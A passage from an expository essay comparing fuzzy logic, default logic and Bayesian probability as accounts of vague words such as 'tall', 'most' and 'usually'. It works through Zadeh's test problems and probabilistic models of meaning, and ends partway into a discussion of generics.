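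Fuzzy logicians sometimes defend grades by arguing that vague words save effort. Fermüller, in *On the Algorithmic Complexity of Vague Descriptions*, agrees that "rather short" can be a better answer than "1651 millimeters". He also agrees that neither supervaluationism nor epistemicism measures how much information the vague answer leaves out. But he finds that fuzzy models don't measure it either. A grade between 0 and 1 generally takes more bits to transmit than a plain yes or no, so the usual fuzzy model of "tall" is more complicated than a two-valued one.

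### "Usually" as a rule with exceptions

"Usually" can be a quantifier over occasions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the quantifier expressions of English. "Usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm" is then true if he does so on most days. But we often want to know about today, and, as with the professors and their PhDs, a frequency doesn't settle a single case. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, is designed to get from what usually happens to a conclusion about a single case.

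A default is a rule of inference that applies only if nothing we know rules out its conclusion. The default for birds lets us conclude that something flies if it is a bird and nothing we know rules out that it flies. If all we know about Tweety is that it is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, we withdraw the conclusion. In classical logic, by contrast, a new premise can never remove a conclusion. Our reason for believing "Tweety flies" was provisional, but the sentence itself is still either true or false throughout.

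Reiter's logic gives conflicting conclusions when the exception also has exceptions. Suppose that "penguins don't fly" is another default. A penguin is a bird, so both rules apply, and whichever one we use first blocks the other. The logic then allows two sets of beliefs, one in which Tweety flies and one in which it doesn't. We can fix this by adding "unless it is a penguin" to the rule for birds, but we would have to do the same for ostriches, kiwis and every other exception.

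The philosopher Ernest Adams had developed a theory of conditionals that avoids this, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl applied it to defaults in the late 1980s. On their reading, "birds fly" means that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is very close to 1. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the defaults close enough to 1.

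Suppose three defaults each have a probability of at least 0.99: birds fly, penguins don't fly, and penguins are birds. Out of 10,000 penguins, at most 100 fly and at least 9,900 are birds, so at most about 1 percent of the penguins that are birds fly. We can therefore conclude that penguins that are birds don't fly, without listing penguins as an exception. It also follows that birds are normally not penguins, since otherwise too many birds would be unable to fly.

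If we replace "normally" with "more than half", the first conclusion no longer follows. Suppose, contrary to fact, that only 51 of 100 penguins are birds, and that 51 of the 100 don't fly. The 51 that don't fly could be the 49 non-birds and two of the birds, in which case 49 of the 51 birds fly.

Similarly, if birds normally fly and normally sing, then on the Adams–Pearl reading they normally do both. But if 60 percent of birds fly and 60 percent sing, as few as 20 percent might do both. In each column of the table, "birds fly", "birds sing" and "penguins don't fly" are premises of the same type, but that type differs between columns.

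| Conclusion | "More than half" | Default logic | Adams–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety, a bird, flies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tweety, a bird, flies and sings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tweety, a red bird, flies | No | Yes | No |
| Tweety, a penguin and a bird, doesn't fly | No | Undecided | Yes |
| At least 51 of 100 birds fly | Yes | No | No |

One weakness of the Adams–Pearl reading is that "birds fly" doesn't imply that red birds fly, because red birds might be as exceptional as penguins. Pearl's System Z (1990) adds the assumption that everything is as normal as the defaults permit, which implies that red birds fly. But because penguins are exceptional in not flying, System Z treats them as abnormal birds in every respect, so "birds have wings" doesn't imply that penguins have wings. Pearl and his colleagues later used maximum entropy to fix this.

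The fuzzy reply is based on the last row of the table. Defaults contain no quantities, and some decisions need them. In Zadeh's bet on a box of mostly black balls, drawing a black ball pays one dollar and drawing a white ball costs two. The default "balls from this box are black" implies that the next ball is black, so the bet looks good. But if 60 percent of the balls are black, the player loses an average of 20 cents per draw. Reading the default as a probability close to 1 is worse, because it gives an expected gain of almost a dollar. The two-valued statement that more than half of the balls are black gives the correct limit, an expected loss of less than 50 cents.

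Small exceptions also add up. If each of ten flights "usually" leaves on time, the Adams–Pearl rules imply that usually all ten do. But if the flights are independent and each has a 0.8 probability of leaving on time, the probability that all ten do is only about 11 percent. A lottery is a harder case because each of 1,000 tickets will normally lose but one must win, and no set of probabilities brings all these statements arbitrarily close to 1. They are therefore inconsistent under the theory, whereas numerical probabilities can accommodate them by giving each ticket a 0.999 probability of losing.

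## The Bayesian reply: answers to Zadeh's test problems

Default logic is a way to reason without numbers about what usually happens. Bayesians wanted to keep the numbers, and some thought nothing else was needed. Cheeseman (1985) attacked both default logic and fuzzy logic in *In Defense of Probability* and concluded that "probability is all that is needed". He thought "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be replaced with "most birds fly", which is one piece of evidence about whether a particular bird flies.

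### Probability as belief

Peter Cheeseman, then at SRI International, a research institute in California, thought the rival theories all came from treating probabilities as frequencies. A vague boundary has no obvious frequency, so Zadeh had looked for another theory. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of belief in a proposition, given particular evidence. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which face it favours, should give a six a probability of 1/6, just as for a fair die. She expects further throws to change that probability for the loaded die, but not for the fair one.

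This answer relies on the maximum entropy rule, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Cheeseman admitted that the rule assumes the known facts are complete, so its predictions can turn out wrong. He thought this was useful, because a failed prediction shows that some information is missing.

In a companion paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman (1985) argued that fuzzy methods represent things exactly as probability does, and that probability assumes less where the calculations differ. The min rule may be an example. If Anna is tall with probability 0.75 and rich with probability 0.4, the probability that she is both can be anything from 0.15 to 0.4, but the min rule always gives the highest value, 0.4. That is a strong assumption if the numbers are probabilities, but Zadeh denied that they were.

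Cheeseman also offered a probabilistic account of vague words. Each word has a prototype, and an object's degree of membership is how likely its features would be if it belonged to the set. This works badly for height. Hardly any tall people are 210 cm, so a person of that height has a low degree of membership in "tall", yet everyone would call them tall. Comparing sets helps, because 210 cm is even less likely for a short person, but the degree for "tall" is still low. The Bayesian who later answered Zadeh's test problems instead used the probability of the word given the height.

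Cheeseman's most general argument uses a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox about real numbers that measure how plausible statements are. If the numbers agree with ordinary logic at the ends of the scale, are the same for equivalent problems, and meet a few similar conditions, they must obey the rules of probability. Fuzzy grades break the condition about equivalent problems. In classical logic, "Anna is tall" is equivalent to "Anna is tall and rich, or tall and not rich". But if she is tall to degree 0.75 and rich to degree 0.4, the longer sentence is true only to degree 0.6. A fuzzy logician can reply that the two sentences are equivalent only in two-valued logic, so the theorem assumes the point in dispute.

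Dubois and Prade wrote a partial reply to Cheeseman, *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (posted online in 2013), in which they argued that the newer theories were useful for vagueness in particular.

### Lindley's scoring-rule argument

The British statistician Dennis Lindley was at least as confident as Cheeseman. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged his opponents by claiming that probability could do anything the alternatives could, and do it better. Lindley (1990) later complained that "fuzzy folk" did not realize that the rules of probability follow from simpler principles.

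His own derivation, from 1982, imagines that someone states a number for each of several sentences and pays a penalty once the truth is known. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out its premises:

- Every sentence is either true or false, and the penalty for a number *x* is *f*(*x*, 1) if the sentence is true and *f*(*x*, 0) if it is false.
- The total penalty is the sum of the separate ones.
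- Nobody should state a set of numbers if another set would never do worse and would sometimes do better.
- There is exactly one sensible number for a certain truth and a lower one for a certain falsehood.
- The penalties change smoothly with *x*, apart from some technical details.

Suppose someone thinks it fully possible that John is under 30, and possible to degree 0.6 that he is not, and states 1 and 0.6 as her numbers. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, hers is 0.36 if John is under 30 and 1.16 if he is not. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would have lowered these penalties to 0.18 and 0.98. So on Lindley's premises she should not use possibilities as her numbers.

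The theorem does not require the stated numbers to be probabilities. It requires that the formula

*P*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*, 0) / (*f*′(*x*, 0) − *f*′(*x*, 1))

turns them into probabilities, where *f*′ is the rate at which the penalty changes with *x*. With squared errors, *P*(*x*) is just *x*. With cubed errors, someone who believes a sentence with probability 0.9 pays least on average by stating 0.75, and the formula turns 0.75 back into 0.9. If three outcomes are equally likely, she does best by stating about 0.41 for each, and these numbers add up to 1.24.

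The cubed case shows why Lindley went too far in concluding that all the rival measures were inadmissible. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, reworked the argument as a game and found that large classes of measures, including some used in fuzzy logic, pass Lindley's test even though their values don't add up like probabilities. Zadeh's possibility measures do not pass, but measures that do can approximate them as closely as we like. Goodman and colleagues also showed that if we combine the penalties in another way instead of adding them, some acceptable measures cannot be turned into probabilities at all.

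A fuzzy logician can object more simply by rejecting the first premise. Suppose we know that Anna is 180 cm, which makes her tall to degree 0.75 on the standard curve. If "Anna is tall" is therefore true to degree 0.75, then 0.75 is exactly right, and there is no reason to penalize it for differing from 0 or 1. Molinari extends Lindley's result to several non-classical logics, but only to those in which the ideal degree of belief in a sentence is always 0 or 1, which excludes Zadeh's grades.

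Someone who gives up bivalence can still keep probability. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, applies a betting argument to logics in which the degrees of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the degrees of A and B, as they do under the min and max rules. A bet on "the person picked is tall" would pay 75 cents if the person is tall to degree 0.75. For the ten Swedes in the worked example, the fair price is 72 cents because their average grade is 0.72. The argument supports Zadeh's definition of the probability of a fuzzy event.

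### The probability that a speaker says "tall"

A Bayesian can't work out from arguments of this kind how to handle "most Swedes are tall". That question came up repeatedly on the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence community's mailing list between 2000 and 2004.

Laskey (2000), in *Fuzzy sets vs. Bayesian Network*, agreed that fuzzy logicians had noticed something important, because even if she knew how tall her son Robbie would be as an adult, she would not know whether he would be tall. But she had tried "in vain" to get fuzzy researchers to explain what a membership grade means in practice. Probabilities have several practical meanings, and she thought competent modellers usually got nearly the same answers whichever one they used.

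Only one proposal for grades made sense to Laskey, who credited it to Judea Pearl among others. Under this proposal, the grade of a height in "tall" is proportional to the probability that a typical person in that context would use the word for someone of that height. Hearing "Robbie is tall" is then ordinary evidence about his height. Suppose that 175, 180 and 185 cm were equally likely beforehand. Their grades on the standard curve are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so their probabilities after hearing the sentence are about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. Laskey also suggested a variant based on how useful it would be to call Robbie tall, which could take account of the consequences of misusing the word. But she knew that most fuzzy-logic researchers meant something else by a grade, and she had never seen anyone work out whether the proposal leads to rules like theirs.

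In January 2004, a subscriber who signed as Jason (apparently Jason Palmer) used the same idea to answer five of Zadeh's test problems. Jason accepted that "tall" has no hard boundary, but pointed out that a person who has to answer yes or no will give one answer or the other. A judge may find it unclear whether a roller skater broke a law, but still has to rule, and what happens to the skater depends on the ruling. So we don't need to ask how far she broke the law, only how probable each ruling is, given what she did. In the same way, we can replace the grade of "tall" with the classification probability, which is the probability that a speaker would call someone of a given height tall.

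This fits courts better than conversation. People who are free to answer "sort of" often do, and forcing them to say yes or no hides their hesitation. It is also unclear whose answers count. A classification probability of 0.5 could mean that half of all speakers always call a 175 cm person tall, or that every speaker does so half the time.

But the replacement leaves the arithmetic unchanged. If the classification probabilities follow the standard curve, adding them up for the ten Swedes gives an expected 7.2 people called tall, the same as Zadeh's sigma-count. Dividing by ten gives 0.72, the probability that a speaker would call a randomly picked one tall. (For this purpose the grades must equal the classification probabilities and not just be proportional to them, as in Laskey's version. Halving them all would leave our conclusions about Robbie unchanged, but it would reduce 0.72 to 0.36.)

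The two sides can agree on the share of tall Swedes when they know everybody's height, but they differ when the heights are unknown. Zadeh keeps every population that fits the sentence "Most adult Swedes are tall" and grades each possible average height by how well the best-fitting population with that average fits the sentence. The Bayesian looks for one probability distribution over heights.

### The average height of Swedes

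For the Swedes problem, Jason proposes choosing the classification probabilities and a probability that fits "most", then finding the maximum-entropy distribution of heights that satisfies both. Jason did not carry out the calculation, but it is short.

Suppose again that heights lie between 150 and 200 cm, and let "most" mean 0.75. Without the sentence "Most adult Swedes are tall", maximum entropy makes all heights equally likely, so the average is 175 cm. With the sentence, maximum entropy makes the probability of a height *h* proportional to e^(λ·tall(*h*)), and λ must be about 1.53 for the probability of "tall" to be 0.75. Any height above 185 cm is then about 4.6 times as likely as any height below 165 cm, and the average rises to 183.1 cm.

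Most people would expect this kind of answer, a single estimate somewhat higher than before. Under the fuzzy solution, by contrast, every average from 178 to 200 cm is fully possible. But the Bayesian estimate depends on its assumptions.

| Heights allowed | Meaning of "most" | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| 150–200 cm | 0.6 | 178.2 cm |
| 150–200 cm | 0.75 | 183.1 cm |
| 150–200 cm | 0.9 | 188.0 cm |
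| 100–200 cm | 0.75 | 178.7 cm |
| 150–220 cm | 0.75 | 189.6 cm |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 6.8 cm | 0.75 | 181.2 cm |

Raising the maximum allowed height from 200 to 220 cm adds more than 6 cm to the average, although it adds no information about Swedes. In the fuzzy solution, the same change only extends the range of fully possible averages. Maximum entropy is sensitive to the upper limit because it spreads probability over the whole allowed range. With a range of 150–200 cm, it puts 53 percent of Swedes at 185 cm or taller and 35 percent at 190 cm or taller. Cheeseman would presumably answer that these silly figures are useful because they show that we know more about human height than we put in. Adding the bell curve fixes the problem, as it did for the lower end of the fuzzy answer.

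The precision of the answer is harder to defend. Cheeseman justifies maximum entropy on the grounds that it picks the distribution that arises in the largest number of possible worlds. For a population of eight million, nearly all the worlds that satisfy the constraint have an average height extremely close to 183.1 cm. Taken literally, the method would make us almost certain of the average to within a millimetre, based on one vague sentence. Jason's suggestion of treating the meaning of "most" as uncertain helps. If "most" could mean any proportion from 0.6 to 0.9, the average could be anything from about 178 to 188 cm, which is closer to what a sensible listener would believe.

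### Balls in a box

In a reply, Konrad, another subscriber, quoted Zadeh's two versions of the balls-in-a-box problem. In the measured version, a box contains 20 black and white balls, over 70 percent are black, and there are three times as many black balls as white. There must be 15 black and 5 white balls, so the probability of drawing a white one is 0.25. In the worded version, the box contains *about* 20 balls, *most* are black, and there are *several* times as many black balls as white. Konrad remarked that the difference lies in the interpretation of language, not in perception.

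Jason noticed that the number of balls hardly matters. If there are *T* times as many black balls as white ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/(1 + *T*). That is 0.25 if *T* is 3 and 0.17 if *T* is 5. If every value of *T* between 3 and 5 is equally likely, the average probability is 0.20, and a Bayesian who had to bet on one draw would use that figure.

Jason proposed modelling *T* with an average of 3 and "some variance", using the gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. This doesn't fully capture the information that most of the balls are black. If the standard deviation is 1.7, there is about an 8 percent chance that *T* is below 1, in which case most of the balls are white. The Bayesian would have to rule out those values.

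Zadeh's solution translates the sentences into equations. The total is "about 20", the number of black balls is both "most" times "about 20" and "several" times the number of white balls, and the probability is the number of white balls divided by "about 20". He left the equations to be solved by fuzzy integer programming, a search over whole numbers. We can solve them by hand for a box of exactly 20 balls. Suppose the grade of "several" is 0 when the ratio of black to white balls is 2, rises to 1 at a ratio of 3, stays there up to 5, and falls to 0 at 8.

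| White balls | Probability of white | Grade of "most" | Grade of "several" | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the fuzzy solution, the probability with the highest possibility is 0.20, the same as the Bayesian's average. Both solutions depend on an invented curve for "several". The fuzzy solution shows more clearly which answers are consistent with the wording, and the Bayesian one gives a number to bet with.

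### When Robert gets home

Zadeh (2001), in *Robert Example*, claimed that classical probability theory cannot answer questions about Robert's return from work. In the example, someone wants to phone Robert at 6:30 pm and can place either of two kinds of call. A person-to-person call costs *a*, but only if Robert comes to the phone. A station-to-station call costs a smaller amount, *b*, whoever answers. If somebody always answers and Robert is home with probability P, the expected costs are *a*P and *b*, so the person-to-person call is cheaper on average if P is below *b*/*a*.

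Zadeh gave three versions of the information. In the simplest, Robert usually returns at about 6:00. In the next, he usually leaves the office at about 5:30 and usually takes about 30 minutes to get home. In the hardest, his travel time also depends on when he leaves. It is usually about 25 minutes if he leaves at about 5:15 and about 35 minutes if he leaves at about 5:45.

The middle version is a routine probability exercise once we supply numbers. Suppose Robert's departure time follows a bell curve around 5:30 with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and his travel time independently follows a bell curve around 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. His arrival time then averages 6:00, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 minutes. The probability that he is home by 6:15 is 0.91, and by 6:30 it is over 0.99. Zadeh also asked for the earliest time at which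 the probability is high. If "high" means 0.9, that time is about 6:14.

The hardest version is only slightly harder. Each minute's delay in leaving adds a third of a minute to the journey, so the standard deviation of the arrival time rises to about 14.2 minutes and the probability of being home by 6:15 falls to 0.85.

Jason set up the middle version in the same way but proposed integrating over a small window around 6:15. That gives the probability that Robert *arrives* at about 6:15, not that he is already home. With a window of five minutes either side, this probability is 0.15. The mistake is easy to correct, but because of it the 2004 reply did not answer Zadeh's question.

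The treatment of "usually" is a bigger weakness. A bell curve represents it as a narrow spread of return times, as if Robert were only slightly late on unusual days. But on those days he might go out to dinner or stay at home with a cold. Suppose the bell curve describes 80 percent of his days and we know nothing about the rest. Then the probability that he is home by 6:30 is between 0.80 and almost 1. The fuzzy method gives much the same result for the simplest version of the problem. If "usually" has the same curve as "most", and a return after 6:30 does not count as "about 6:00" at all, then every probability from 0.8 to 1 is fully possible, and possibility falls as the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

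In a later message, Zadeh asked when he would reach the airport if he left his hotel at about 10 and the drive usually took about 30 minutes. He correctly stressed that fuzzy and random variables combine by different rules. Fuzzy arithmetic adds the widths of the two curves, so 10 minutes of leeway and 5 more make 15. Probability gives a standard deviation of 11.2 minutes if the two quantities are independent, because an early departure will sometimes offset a slow journey. Neither the hotel sentence nor the middle version of the Robert problem says they are independent, and the hardest version in effect rules this out. If every late departure meant a correspondingly slow journey, the standard deviation would be 15 minutes, and Robert would be home by 6:15 with probability 0.84 instead of 0.91.

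### Probabilities of probabilities

In each of these problems, the Bayesian can also be unsure of the numbers. She can assign probabilities to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 as values of "most" instead of fixing it at 0.75. Laskey had mentioned such second-order probabilities as one way to handle imprecision.

In September 2001, Zadeh sent Laskey two objections to second-order probabilities. The first was that they have to be exact too, which is hardly more realistic than exact first-order ones. The second was that if we average over them at the end, as we usually do, we could have used the average from the start.

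His first objection is fair, but it applies equally to membership curves. Cheeseman had already accepted much of the second one. He argued that one number is enough if we have to decide now and cannot gather more evidence, but that the spread matters when we can still learn more. His example is a black box that puts out decimal digits. Before seeing any, we give the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. After seeing 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times, we still say 0.1, but we expect further digits to change that estimate very little.

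Averaging at the start can give a wrong answer even without new evidence. Suppose we know that one box has 20 percent white balls, and that another is equally likely to have 10 or 30 percent. The probability of a white ball on one draw is 0.2 for both boxes. But if we draw twice with replacement, the probability of two white balls is 0.04 for the first box and 0.05 for the second. So averaging the second box's possible percentages to 20 gives the right answer only for a single draw.

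Jason (2005) went further and doubted that imprecise probabilities are well defined. On this view, an uncertain probability is an unknown quantity in a model, and averaging over its possible values gives one ordinary distribution for the outcome. Jason also pointed out that we can't choose the imprecision freely, since three mutually exclusive outcomes, for example, cannot all have probabilities above 0.5. This is right, and it means we should check that the ranges are consistent, but it isn't an argument against using them.

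Jonathan Weiss, who joined the exchange with Laskey, thought that people were confusing uncertainty about a probability with vagueness in the description of an event. Someone may be unsure whether the probability that Jane gets home before 6:30 is exactly 75 percent, even though "before 6:30" is clear. Second-order probabilities suit this case. Or they may know the exact distribution of her arrival times and ask how probable it is that she arrives "early", which is not clear. A Bayesian then needs something like the probability that a speaker would call a given arrival time early.

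### Whether the problems were solved

During the same exchange, Zadeh told another correspondent that "no acceptable solutions" to his problems had been put forward because, he said, probability theory has nothing like the sigma-count. But classification probabilities provide exactly such a count.

Zadeh had better grounds for complaint in the details of the 2004 reply, which Jason called "admittedly simplistic". Besides using the wrong integral for Robert, the reply makes a mistake on another problem, in which Zadeh asked for the average temperature in Berkeley if it is usually not very cold and usually not very hot. Jason answered an abstract version of this problem with a formula that adds the contributions of the small and large values but omits everything in between. If 10 percent of days are cold and average 5°C, 10 percent are hot and average 35°C, and the rest average 18°C, the formula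 gives 4°C instead of the correct 18.4°C.

These errors can be corrected without fuzzy logic, so Zadeh's claim that probability cannot solve the problems seems wrong. All three worked problems have Bayesian answers as concrete as the fuzzy ones, though neither the Bayesian answers nor Zadeh's can be derived from the sentences alone. Zadeh later objected that Bayesian models fit the meaning of ordinary language less well and need more computation, because words have elastic meanings rather than probable ones. The objection about computation fails for the Swedes problem, where maximum entropy requires solving one equation with one unknown, while Zadeh's method requires a search over all populations.

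Laskey objected when Zadeh attributed to her the view that probability was sufficient. She said that she always declined to take a position on that question. She found decision theory the most natural way to think about problems, and would bet on probability outlasting fuzzy logic, but she did not think that everyone should work as she did. To change her mind, a critic would have to show both that decision theory was inadequate and that the alternative was at least as good. She wrote that whenever someone had offered her such a case, she had either found a decision-theoretic method that beat the alternative or explained in decision-theoretic terms why the alternative worked better.

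Her demand is reasonable, but that last option makes the challenge hard for a Bayesian to lose, since he can credit decision theory with any rival's success. It is also unclear what would count as doing better. For Swedish men born in 1990, the share of tall people on the standard curve is 0.77 and the average height is 181.7 cm. Given that share and a height range of 150 to 200 cm, maximum entropy puts the average at 183.7 cm, two centimetres too high. The fuzzy solution is not wrong, since it rates 181.7 cm as fully possible, but it gives 199 cm the same rating. A tailor who had to cut one size of suit for all these men would probably find the Bayesian's estimate more useful.

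## "Tall" as an uncertain cut-off: probability in the study of meaning

The Bayesian answers to Zadeh's test problems all depend on the probability that a speaker would call someone of a given height tall. Their proponents assumed this probability, much as fuzzy logicians assume their curves. Linguists and cognitive scientists have since tried to derive the probability from a theory of meaning in which "tall" means "at or above a cut-off". Given any particular cut-off, the word is true or false of each person, but hearers are uncertain where the cut-off lies.

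Cut-offs of this kind are common in linguistics. According to *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, semanticists take "expensive" to mean roughly "more expensive than some threshold that depends on context", but leave open how context sets the threshold. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed that hearers infer the threshold by probabilistic reasoning. Their model is part of a wider programme, and in a handbook chapter, Goodman and Lassiter (2014) ask how sentence meanings act as constraints on possible worlds. Zadeh also treated sentences as constraints, but he thought that probability theory could not express them.

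### Guessing the height and the cut-off together

The model has three steps.

1. A literal listener knows how common each height is and where the cut-off lies. When she hears "tall", she rules out the heights below the cut-off and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.
2. A speaker knows the person's height and the cut-off, and chooses between saying "tall" and saying nothing. The more the word would raise the literal listener's probability for the true height, the likelier he is to say it. Saying it also costs some effort.
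3. A second listener knows neither the height nor the cut-off. She considers every combination of the two and asks how likely the speaker would be to say "tall" in each case.

In symbols, the speaker chooses an utterance *u* with a probability proportional to

exp(α[ln *L*(*h* | *u*, θ) − *C*(*u*)]),

where *h* is the height, θ the cut-off, *L* the literal listener's probability, *C* the cost and α a number for how choosy the speaker is. Linglib, an online library of linguistic theories, gives the last step as a product: the second listener multiplies the speaker's probability by the prior probabilities of the height and of the cut-off.

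Suppose that people are 165, 175 or 185 cm tall, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and that the cut-off is equally likely to be 170 or 180 cm. Let α be 1, and let the effort of saying "tall" halve the word's weight. If the cut-off is 170 cm, hearing "tall" raises the probability of 185 cm from 0.25 to 0.33. Halving 0.33 gives "tall" a weight of 0.17, while silence has a weight of 0.25, so the speaker describes a person of 185 cm as "tall" with probability 0.4. The probability is the same for a person of 175 cm. If the cut-off is 180 cm, hearing "tall" raises the probability of 185 cm to 1, and the speaker uses the word for a person of that height with probability 0.67.

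| Height | Cut-off | Prior probability | Speaker says "tall" | Probability after "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 cm | either | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 cm | 170 cm | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 175 cm | 180 cm | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 185 cm | 170 cm | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 185 cm | 180 cm | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The listener gives 185 cm a probability of 0.57 and the higher cut-off a probability of 0.36. If she had considered only whether "tall" was true, the figures would have been 0.5 and 0.25. Both are higher when she also considers the speaker, because he has more reason to use the word when it is informative. If α is 4 instead of 1, the probabilities rise to 0.77 and 0.66.

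With a realistic spread of heights, the most probable cut-offs are neither very low nor very high. A low one makes "tall" true of nearly everyone, so the word is hardly worth saying, and a high one makes it true of hardly anyone. If all cut-offs are equally likely beforehand and α is above 1, the share of the group above the most probable cut-off is e^(−*C*)/(α − 1)^(1/α), where *C* is the cost of saying "tall". With α at 4 and *C* at 2, that is about 10 percent. For Swedes born in 1990, the cut-off is then about 190 cm for men and 176 cm for women. Unlike the fuzzy method, this one doesn't require a separate curve to be drawn for each comparison class, although someone still has to choose the class. But the results depend on *C*, which is hard to measure. Lowering it to 1 raises the share to 28 percent and lowers the cut-offs to 186 and 172 cm.

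*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) points out another limit. Lassiter and Goodman's speaker knows the exact height, so their model does not by itself explain why someone unsure of a height might prefer a vague word.

### The standard curve as a spread of cut-offs

An uncertain cut-off is enough to produce the standard curve for "tall". Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 165 to 185 cm. A person of 175 cm is tall if the cut-off is 175 cm or lower, which has probability 0.5. For a person of *h* cm in that range, the probability is (*h* − 165)/20, the same as the fuzzy grade. This is one answer to Laskey's question about what a grade means in practice, though not one that Zadeh would have accepted.

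Hearing "tall" then shifts probability towards greater heights, as in Laskey's example about her son. *Explaining vague language* (2024) proves a general inequality of this kind, in which "tall" raises the probability of greater heights relative to that of smaller ones.

The same spread explains the appeal of the sorites paradox. "If a person of 180 cm is tall, then so is a person of 179.9 cm" is false only if the cut-off falls within that millimetre, which has probability 0.005. Each of the 200 steps from 185 down to 165 cm therefore has probability 0.995 of being true. But the probabilities of being false add up to 1 over the 200 steps, so one of the steps must be false.

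Zadeh's question about the average height also has an answer. If "most" means more than half and heights are symmetrical around the average, most Swedes are tall exactly when the average is above the cut-off. Imagine a listener who initially thinks the average is equally likely to be anything from 160 to 180 cm. Hearing "most Swedes are tall" leads her to rule out averages below 165 cm and favour the higher ones, so her estimate rises from 170 to 175 cm. She still considers any average between 165 and 180 cm possible, which is more sensible than the near-certainty that maximum entropy produced. Her estimate matches the real average for Swedes born in 1990, about 175 cm, only by coincidence, since a starting range of 150 to 200 cm would have given 186.8 cm.

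### Two populations with the same sigma-count

The two theories agree about individuals but not about groups. For example, every adult in one country might be 175 cm tall, while in another half might be 160 cm and half 190 cm.

| | Everyone 175 cm | Half 160 cm, half 190 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-count, as a share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzy degree of "most are tall" | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that all are tall | 0.5 | 0 |
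| Probability that exactly half are tall | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that more than half are tall | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first country, a single cut-off makes either everybody or nobody tall. In the second, any cut-off from 165 to 185 cm makes exactly half the people tall. The *expected* share of tall people is 0.5 in both, so the sigma-count cannot distinguish them.

The cut-off view seems right here. "About half of them are tall" describes the second country well but would be strange to say of the first, where everyone is the same height. Yet on any curve for "about half" that peaks at 0.5, the sigma-count makes the sentence fully true of both countries. A fuzzy logician can reply that a sigma-count of one half may also mean that everyone is half tall. That is a fair reading of the number, but the formula for "about half" uses only the number, so it gives the same result under either reading.

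However, this is a fault of the sigma-count, not of fuzzy logic as a whole. Yager's ordered weighted averaging gives "most are tall" a degree of 0.5 in the first country and 0 in the second. His method amounts to applying each cut-off to everybody and averaging the results, so a defender of the cut-off view could adopt it unchanged.

### Choosing between "some", "most" and "all"

People use quantity words as if their boundaries were gradual. In *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland asked 600 people to complete the sentence "___ of the circles are red" for pictures of 432 red and black circles. Each person described ten pictures, and the instructions discouraged exact numbers. Seventeen expressions, from "none" and "hardly any" to "almost all" and "all", made up 87 percent of the answers. As the number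 of red circles changed, the use of these expressions rose and fell gradually, and each was most common in a limited range. Van Tiel and colleagues cite Zadeh, among others, for the view that two-valued meanings cannot explain such patterns.

Their own explanation is that speakers choose the most informative true word. Suppose that "some" means at least one and "most" means more than half. "Some" is then true of 432 possible numbers of red circles, "most" of 216 and "all" of just one. If 324 circles are red, "most" is twice as informative as "some". If all 432 are red, "all" is 216 times as informative as "most". So people rarely say "most" when "all" is true, even though "most" is also true. The boundaries are gradual because people can only estimate how many of the circles are red.

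To test this, van Tiel and colleagues fitted four models to the answers. In each model, words had either sharp thresholds or fuzzy meanings, and the speaker cared either only about truth or also about being informative. They then checked the models against answers from 200 new people, and another 200 people rated each model's word choices from 0 to 100.

| Meanings | Speaker | Fit to new answers (nearer 0 is better) | Rating compared with people's own words |
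|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Truthful | −1717 | −2.25 |
| Fuzzy | Truthful | −1660 | −0.99 |
| Sharp | Truthful and informative | −1625 | −0.77 |
| Fuzzy | Truthful and informative | −1675 | −1.41 |

The model that combined sharp meanings with an informative speaker fit best, and it was the only model whose words were not rated significantly worse than people's own. The result refutes the claim that gradual use requires gradual meanings. It is weaker evidence against Zadeh's theory, because the fuzzy meanings in the test were bell-shaped curves around a typical value. On such a curve, "most" becomes less true as the share of red circles approaches 100 percent, whereas Zadeh's curve for "most" stays at 1. An informative speaker who used Zadeh's curve would also avoid "most" when "all" is true, and might have done as well. Poor counting also does not explain why someone who knows that exactly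 55 percent of the circles are red might still hesitate to say "most".

### Robins, mosquitoes and "birds fly"

Zadeh read "birds can fly" as "most birds can fly". Linguists call such sentences generics, and many generics don't mean "most". "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" does not, although both are true of about half of all robins. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true although very few mosquitoes do.

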